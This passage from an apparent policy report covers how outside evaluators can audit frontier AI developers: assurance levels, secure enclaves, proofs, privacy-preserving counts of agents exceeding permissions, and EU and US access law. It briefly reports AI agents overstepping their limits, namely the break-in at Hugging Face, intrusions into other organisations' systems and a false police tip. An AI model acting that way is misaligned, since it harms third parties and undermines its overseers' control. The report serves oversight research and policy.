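| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems | Heavily; it can't detect deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | A wider audit that includes the company's practices, with more non-public information | Less, because auditors check more of the company's statements themselves |
| AAL-3 | Deeper verification, designed to rule out most serious deception | Only slightly |
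| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that should withstand determined deception | Hardly at all |

AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for developers of the most advanced AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels depend on methods that researchers still have to develop.

The standards measure different things. An evaluator with complete editorial freedom but only a week of queries might satisfy AEF-1 and still offer only limited assurance. Access to every log could support more assurance, but an evaluator with no right to publish would not satisfy AEF-1.

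Transluce's and Apollo's terms are good for transparency, because both organizations can describe what OpenAI withheld. METR's pilot was less transparent, since a company could withdraw without any public record and METR didn't mark every redaction. But the pilot was more independent, because no company could veto the report. Transluce controls its own text, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models makes it hard to report independently on how OpenAI tests the models its staff use. The access OpenAI announced for Apollo was probably adequate, at least for a first stage. If Meinke's account is right, that access is now too narrow for the four claims.

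Transluce's pilot is closest to AAL-1, since it covers selected tests over six weeks. METR's pilot had the breadth of AAL-2 because it looked at whole companies, but it relied heavily on what those companies disclosed about their own incidents. METR's current arrangement at Anthropic has the best chance of reaching AAL-2, because METR has access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and Anthropic can't veto the analysis.

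None of these arrangements comes close to AAL-3. A company that wanted to deceive its evaluators could run a second set of agents on servers they didn't know about, and a right to comment on redactions wouldn't help them find it. To rule that out, evaluators would need a complete list of the company's servers and models from a source the company can't edit, and the power to choose which ones to inspect.

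## Can deep access be given without exposing secrets or users' data?

An evaluator with enough access to rule out deception would also hold much of what a thief would want to steal. Stolen weights are the worst loss because nobody can recall a copied file. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A leaked training method could save a competitor many expensive experiments, and someone who knows how a company's safety filters and monitors work can plan how to evade them. The coding agent's logs contain customers' unreleased code, passwords and private messages.

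Evaluators can also introduce risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. UK AISI also reported an incident during its own hacking tests of seven models. It had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it describes both conditions as central to the incident.

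### Which access carries which risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Their matrix sets types of access against types of harm and marks each combination low, medium or high. These are the high ratings:

| Access | Risks rated high | Example |
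|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Bypassing safeguards | Studying refusals to find wording that gets through |
| Reading weights and activations | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | A weights file in badly configured cloud storage |
| Changing weights, activations or safeguards | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; access that outlasts the evaluation | A hidden backdoor |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the company's methods; accidental exposure | A competitor copies the training process |
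| Internal test results | Accidental exposure | A leaked list of known weaknesses |
| Tools and software around the model | Access that outlasts the evaluation | A compromised tool that keeps a connection open |
| Servers | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the evaluation | A login that nobody cancels |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They drew mainly on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The high rating for theft covers reading weights and activations together, although a thief would gain far less from a few activations than from the weights. The rating is therefore a good reason to refuse an evaluator a copy of the model, but a weak reason to refuse selected activations. The matrix has no row for logs of users' sessions, so it doesn't rate the access that matters most for monitoring deployed agents.

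### Rooms, devices and interfaces

The simplest solution is for evaluators to work where the secrets are already kept. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, including on-site reading rooms, escorts, background checks, accounts that expire automatically, and records of every file a visitor opens. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible" in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. Since then METR has worked on site at OpenAI and on company equipment at Anthropic. This approach works for models of any size because the model doesn't have to be moved. If 200 employees can already see the material, six screened evaluators add only 3% to the number of people who could leak it.

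Some precautions also weaken the evaluation. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries and that contracts require evaluators to destroy data. Reviewing queries may reveal an attempt to copy the model, but it also shows the company the tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, partly to keep their test questions secret. If an evaluator has to destroy the transcripts behind a disputed finding, nobody can check it later. Keeping a sealed copy on the company's premises, which neither side could open or delete alone, would protect the secrets and preserve the evidence.

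An interface can let an evaluator analyse a model's internals without receiving them. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access. To use a deception probe on the coding agent, for example, an evaluator could write a program that trains and applies the probe, test the program on an open model and send it to the developer. The developer would check the program, run it on its own servers and send the evaluator one score per session.

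A hostile program could hide pieces of the weights in its results, so the developer would also limit the size of those results. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. At one megabyte of results a day, copying it would take about 2,700 years. The limit doesn't protect small secrets, such as a system prompt, which would fit into the first day's results. Charnock and colleagues also note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its architecture.

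Such interfaces are practical for the largest models today, since developers already run probes and steering on their own models. But the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the program unchanged and on the right model.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while computing on it, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and an evaluator can use one without showing each other their secrets:

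1. The chip's maker builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software that the enclave has loaded.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. If it matches, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the tests.
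5. Both approve the code for the evaluation. The enclave runs it, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, calls this arrangement a "verifiable clean room". If either side wants to hide part of its code, the enclave can restrict the hidden part to a list of harmless functions that can't send data out.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the method with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the model took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest writing and approving the evaluation, even though everyone was on the same call.

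*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first test with real secrets, in August 2026. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on dangerous requests that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it on harmful content specific to Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. Enclaves of this type slow the computation by less than 5%. As in 2024, the main delay came from human work, this time legal agreements and code review.

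Enclaves are ready for small models, but nobody has shown that they work for the largest. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that enclaves needed "significant efficiency improvements" before they would be viable for frontier models. The August pilot was progress, but it used a small model that fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

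The pilot also gave evaluators only black-box access. They sent prompts and read answers, with better protection for the tests. An enclave could run a probe on the model's activations in the same way, but this one didn't. Testing an agent would be harder still, because an enclave protects secrets by restricting outgoing messages, and a coding agent may need to browse the web.

An enclave's guarantee assumes that the chip maker and the cloud provider won't conspire against the user. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the chip's signature. AVERI also accepted that some of Google's code inside the enclave was closed to inspection. It therefore had to trust Google more than the design intends. Ordinary mistakes can also break the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28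 problems in another enclave system, including one that would have let an insider at Meta load malicious code after the chip had taken the fingerprint.

### Proving a computation without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof would reduce the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. When the evaluator sends a question, the developer returns the answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a developer that had used another model could not produce a valid proof.

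This could help to check that the agent in use is the one that was tested. The developer wouldn't have to prove every answer. If it secretly used another model for 5% of requests, and the evaluator demanded proofs for 100 randomly chosen past answers, the chance of missing every substitution would be

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

The evaluator has to choose the answers after the developer has given them, or the developer could use the right model only for those.

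Proving which model gave an answer takes far more computing than producing the answer, so for the largest models such proofs are still a research project. Brundage and colleagues consider them promising, but Charnock and colleagues write that privacy tools of this kind will probably have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. Even a perfect proof of this kind would not show whether the answer was safe.

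### Users' conversations

Protecting users is a different problem from protecting the model, because the evaluator needs to know what happened in users' sessions, and each common safeguard removes some of that evidence.

The developer can remove names, addresses and passwords from the logs before the evaluator reads them. But if the developer replaces every internet address with the word "address", the evaluator can't tell whether a coding agent sent a file to the customer's own server or to a stranger's. It would be better to give each address its own code, used throughout the logs, and a label showing whether the customer had permitted it. Even then, a session about an unusual product may reveal who the customer is.

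An AI model can also read the logs on the developer's servers and return only summaries, such as the number of sessions in which the agent deleted a file. But the evaluator then can't see what the model misread or wasn't told to look for. Privacy rules also often suppress low counts, because a report that one hospital in a small country had a data leak may identify the hospital. This can hide the rare events the evaluator is looking for.

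Differential privacy, one of the technical safeguards Tlaie and Farrell list, adds random noise to each total so that nobody can tell whether a particular session is in the data. If the noise is typically about 10, a true count of 600 might come out as 591, which is close enough to estimate a rate, but a true count of one would be hard to distinguish from zero. The method therefore can't support or refute a claim that the agent has never done something, because one session is enough to make that claim false and the method is designed to hide individual sessions.

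Contracts under which the developer stores nothing protect users' data most completely, but they also remove the most evidence. If customers with such contracts account for 4 million of 10 million sessions, the evaluator can study only the other 6 million. The missing customers may be banks and hospitals, where a leak would do the most harm. The developer could count forbidden actions during each session and keep only the totals, but nobody could go back to check a count that looked wrong. Technical protection can have the same effect. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a protected cloud store for users' data. The better such systems keep conversations from the company's own staff, the less an evaluator can examine.

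### Counting excess permissions without reading a conversation

Suppose the developer claims that its coding agent exceeds its permissions in at most one session in 10,000. The agent ran 10 million sessions last month, and the developer has logs of all of them. As in Sentinel, the evaluator can send a program to the records instead of collecting them:

1. The developer gives the evaluator invented records in the same format as the real ones.
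2. The evaluator uses them to write a program that compares the target of each tool call with the files, addresses and commands permitted in that session. The program ignores the prompts and the agent's replies.
3. The developer checks that the program returns only totals.
4. The developer runs the program on the logs inside an enclave, and the evaluator receives a signed fingerprint of the software that ran.

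The fourth step is practical today even for a developer of the largest models, because counting tool calls doesn't require running the model. The results might be:

| Version of the agent | Sessions | Sessions that exceeded permissions | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8,000,000 | 320 | 0.4 |
| New | 2,000,000 | 280 | 1.4 |
| Both | 10,000,000 | 600 | 0.6 |

The claim is true for the month as a whole but false for the new version, and the evaluator has learned this without reading anything customers wrote.

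The count covers only formal permissions. If a customer told the agent in conversation to use a server that wasn't on the list, the program would count a violation even though the customer had approved the action. It would also miss harm the agent did within overly broad permissions. Someone has to read the sessions to judge such cases. The evaluator could ask the customers for consent, but those who agree may not be typical.

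The enclave shows which program ran, but not whether the developer gave it all the logs. The evaluator can test this by running 200 sessions through ordinary customer accounts and telling the agent in some of them to open a forbidden file, which it does in, say, 20. The evaluator names the accounts and looks for those sessions only after the developer has committed to a fixed set of logs. If the developer had removed a random half of all sessions with violations, the chance that all 20 would still be there would be about one in a million. If it had lost a random 1% of all sessions, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 was missing.

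This works only if the developer can't recognise the evaluator's accounts. It doesn't work for agents that the developer's own staff use, because an outsider can't add sessions there without an employee's help. For those agents, the evaluator has to trust the developer's claim that the logs are complete, or find server records that someone else keeps.

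## What access does the law require?

A company can withdraw access that it gives an evaluator voluntarily, but a law can penalize the company for refusing access. The European Commission, the EU's executive, currently has the strongest legal powers over AI developers, while independent evaluators have gained few rights of their own.

| Law | Who gets access | To what | Does it reach agents in use? |
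|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, models and, for some products, company premises | Yes, if companies sell them in the EU; lawyers dispute whether it covers internal tests |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Evaluators the company selects | Models and chain of thought | It covers the model behind an agent, but not records of the agent's use |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody; the state receives reports | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Yes, but only as the company describes them |
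| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody; the state receives reports | Incident reports | Yes, but only as the company describes them |
| Three federal US proposals (not law) | Government evaluators | Still open | Possibly |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | Data held by very large platforms and search engines | Only if the agent is part of such a service |

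### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, mainly through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can start by demanding the technical documentation that the law requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system. A developer that supplies incomplete or misleading information can be fined for that alone. By contrast, when OpenAI's first delivery of transcripts to METR had gaps, METR could only point them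 out and ask for the rest.

Article 91 doesn't mention logs of real use. The Commission could plausibly demand a coding agent's monitor alerts and incident files, because they show whether the developer is managing its risks. A demand for logs of every customer's sessions would be harder to justify.

If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Article 92 allows access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code". Source code alone would reveal little about an agent, since most of its behaviour comes from the weights.

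*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) filled this gap in July. Access may now include the weights, the servers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and "all levels of access granted to employees". AI companies promised outside evaluators something similar in September, but under the regulation the Commission decides what that phrase covers. The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be, so a developer can't comply by offering an interface too slow for a serious test.

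The regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. This keeps their test questions secret from the developer. It also removes a record that would help trace a leak, so the Commission may use this power only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

The Commission may have difficulty finding suitable experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude METR or Apollo Research, but they count against the groups that know the companies' systems best. The experts must also keep business secrets confidential, so the public may learn what the Commission decided without seeing the evidence it relied on.

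Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can fine a company for refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation.

The European Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers where the dialogues aren't enough. That may get information faster than a legal fight would, but outsiders can't tell from a private dialogue what the Commission asked for or what the company withheld.

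### From models to agents

These powers concern models, but an agent also has tools, permissions and instructions. The AI Act treats the whole product as an "AI system". Until this summer, national authorities were to supervise most such systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved supervision of many of them to the AI Office. Under the amended *Article 75*, the office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. For example, the AI Office supervises a coding agent that OpenAI sells and runs on an OpenAI model, while a national authority normally supervises an agent that another software company builds on the same model.

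The new Article 75a gives the AI Office powers much like those of an FDA inspector. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal records. They can order a company to provide access to a system, explain how it works, and keep data, including logs and checkpoints that it would otherwise delete. According to Digital Policy Alert, these powers have applied since 2 August.

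With these powers, the AI Office could test a claim that an agent has never sent customers' code to an outside address. After ordering the developer to preserve the logs, it could choose which sessions to read and ask the engineers about gaps. But it may use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, and few of the Act's duties apply to an ordinary coding agent. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The right to enter premises also applies only within the EU, and many of the largest developers' offices and servers are in the United States.

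### The first inquiries

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents in which Anthropic's models got into three other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

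As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin this month, but the decision may slip into January, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The proceedings would be the first formal cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

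*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so if the models involved were not yet on the market, OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover the break-in.

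One good reply is that the exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were real. OpenAI could answer that it never meant to test there, and lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind, not escapes. Another good reply is that the exclusion is hard to apply to a model that is already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been available for months when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, although the reported requests don't concern that incident.

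If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission will have the least power over unreleased models, which are also the hardest for outsiders to see. It could still examine how a developer manages the risks of the models it sells. But an agent could attack another company during a test and remain outside the Act because its developer had not yet released the model. The Act's general scope supports this reading. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market, or that put AI systems on that market or into service there. A model that staff use in San Francisco and nobody sells in Europe fits that description poorly.

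### What counts as "appropriate" access

Independent evaluators appear mainly in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties under the Act. The Code isn't legally binding, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that developers who don't follow it must show the AI Office how they comply by other means. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission, but Meta declined in 2025.

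Companies that sign must have qualified outside evaluators assess their most capable models. A company may go without one if the model is similar to another already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It then has to justify the omission in a report to the AI Office. The second exception could be a loophole while few organisations can do this work, because a company could offer unattractive terms and then truthfully report that no qualified evaluator accepted them.

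The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company can meet this standard through best practice, through the state of the art or through more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to these three terms:

| Wording in the Code | Access level | When Charnock and colleagues think it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | AL1 | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
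| The state of the art | AL2 | A release with a significant jump in abilities |
| More innovative methods | AL3 | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

This mapping is their own reading, and they expect the standards to change. The mapping also shows a weakness in the Code, which defines best practice as whatever developers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If every developer gave evaluators a week of queries and called it the best available method, that could become best practice.

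Evaluators can make a better argument from the words "suitable and necessary". Queries alone are not suitable for finding out whether a model is hiding an ability, no matter how many companies offer only queries. The Code's examples of adequate access include activations and gradients, which Charnock and colleagues place in AL3. But these are only examples, so a company can argue that evaluating its model doesn't require them.

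The Code also requires some access after a model's release. Companies must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These terms give evaluators a stronger right to publish than Transluce has for the internal-only models it tests at OpenAI.

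The list does not include deployment records, and neither do AL1 to AL3. The company has to monitor real use itself, and the Code suggests methods ranging from user feedback to privacy-preserving analysis of logs. None of these methods requires the company to show its logs to anyone outside.

The AI Office sees more than the evaluators do. It receives the company's report on each model without redactions, except those required by national security law, while the public gets a summary at most. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test and describe the access that the company gave its own testers and the outside ones, so the office can see whether the outsiders had less access.

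### State laws: reports without access

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that builds an equally capable model with less computing can stay below the computing threshold.

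SB 53 does not require developers to give outside evaluators any access. Large developers must publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to involve any. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Few laws apply so directly to agents inside AI companies. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and SB 53 gives the state no right to check them against the logs.

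New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, the RAISE Act relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and doesn't give independent evaluators a right of access. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

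The deadlines for reporting an incident differ:

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
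| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The reporting deadline starts under the Code when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, and under SB 53 when the company discovers the incident. A company whose monitors miss an incident therefore isn't required to report it.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't show such a risk. The break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. The false tip to the police probably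 wouldn't count as an incident under either SB 53 or the Code.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they claim. Employees who report serious dangers to the authorities have legal protection, so a false claim may come to light even though no outsider has a right to inspect the evidence.

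### Three proposals in Congress

No federal law in the United States gives outside evaluators access to AI companies' models or logs. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government stop dangerous models. They would leave stricter state laws in place.

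Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to obtain approval before release. That requirement could force a company to give government testers access to a model, but only before release.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting outsiders observe agents at work over time, because it would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR at Anthropic, these evaluators would not need the company's invitation. Their value would still depend on whether they could choose which internal logs to read and publish what they found. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which would give companies a reason of their own to keep good records.

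The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so they would start in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A right that belongs to researchers

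The EU's Digital Services Act can compel online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers outside government. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, applies to a national regulator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and be able to keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.

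The platform can't choose the researcher. If the platform doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, it can ask the regulator to change the request, but it must propose another way to answer the question. The researcher must publish the results free of charge. A similar law for AI agents could let a university team ask in how many sessions an agent exceeded its permissions, and let a regulator decide whether the developer's objections were justified.

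Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data only since 29 October 2025, so the clearest early results concern an older right to data already public on the platforms. Companies have resisted even modest requests under that right. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

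The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly independent audits. Tlaie and Farrell cite these as a precedent for AI, because the auditors can access source code and all the data relevant to the audit. But the platforms choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

Neither right applies to most agents. A chatbot's search function could attract enough users to count as a very large search engine, but a coding agent sold to businesses is neither a platform nor a search engine. An agent that only the developer's staff use has no public users to count toward the size threshold.
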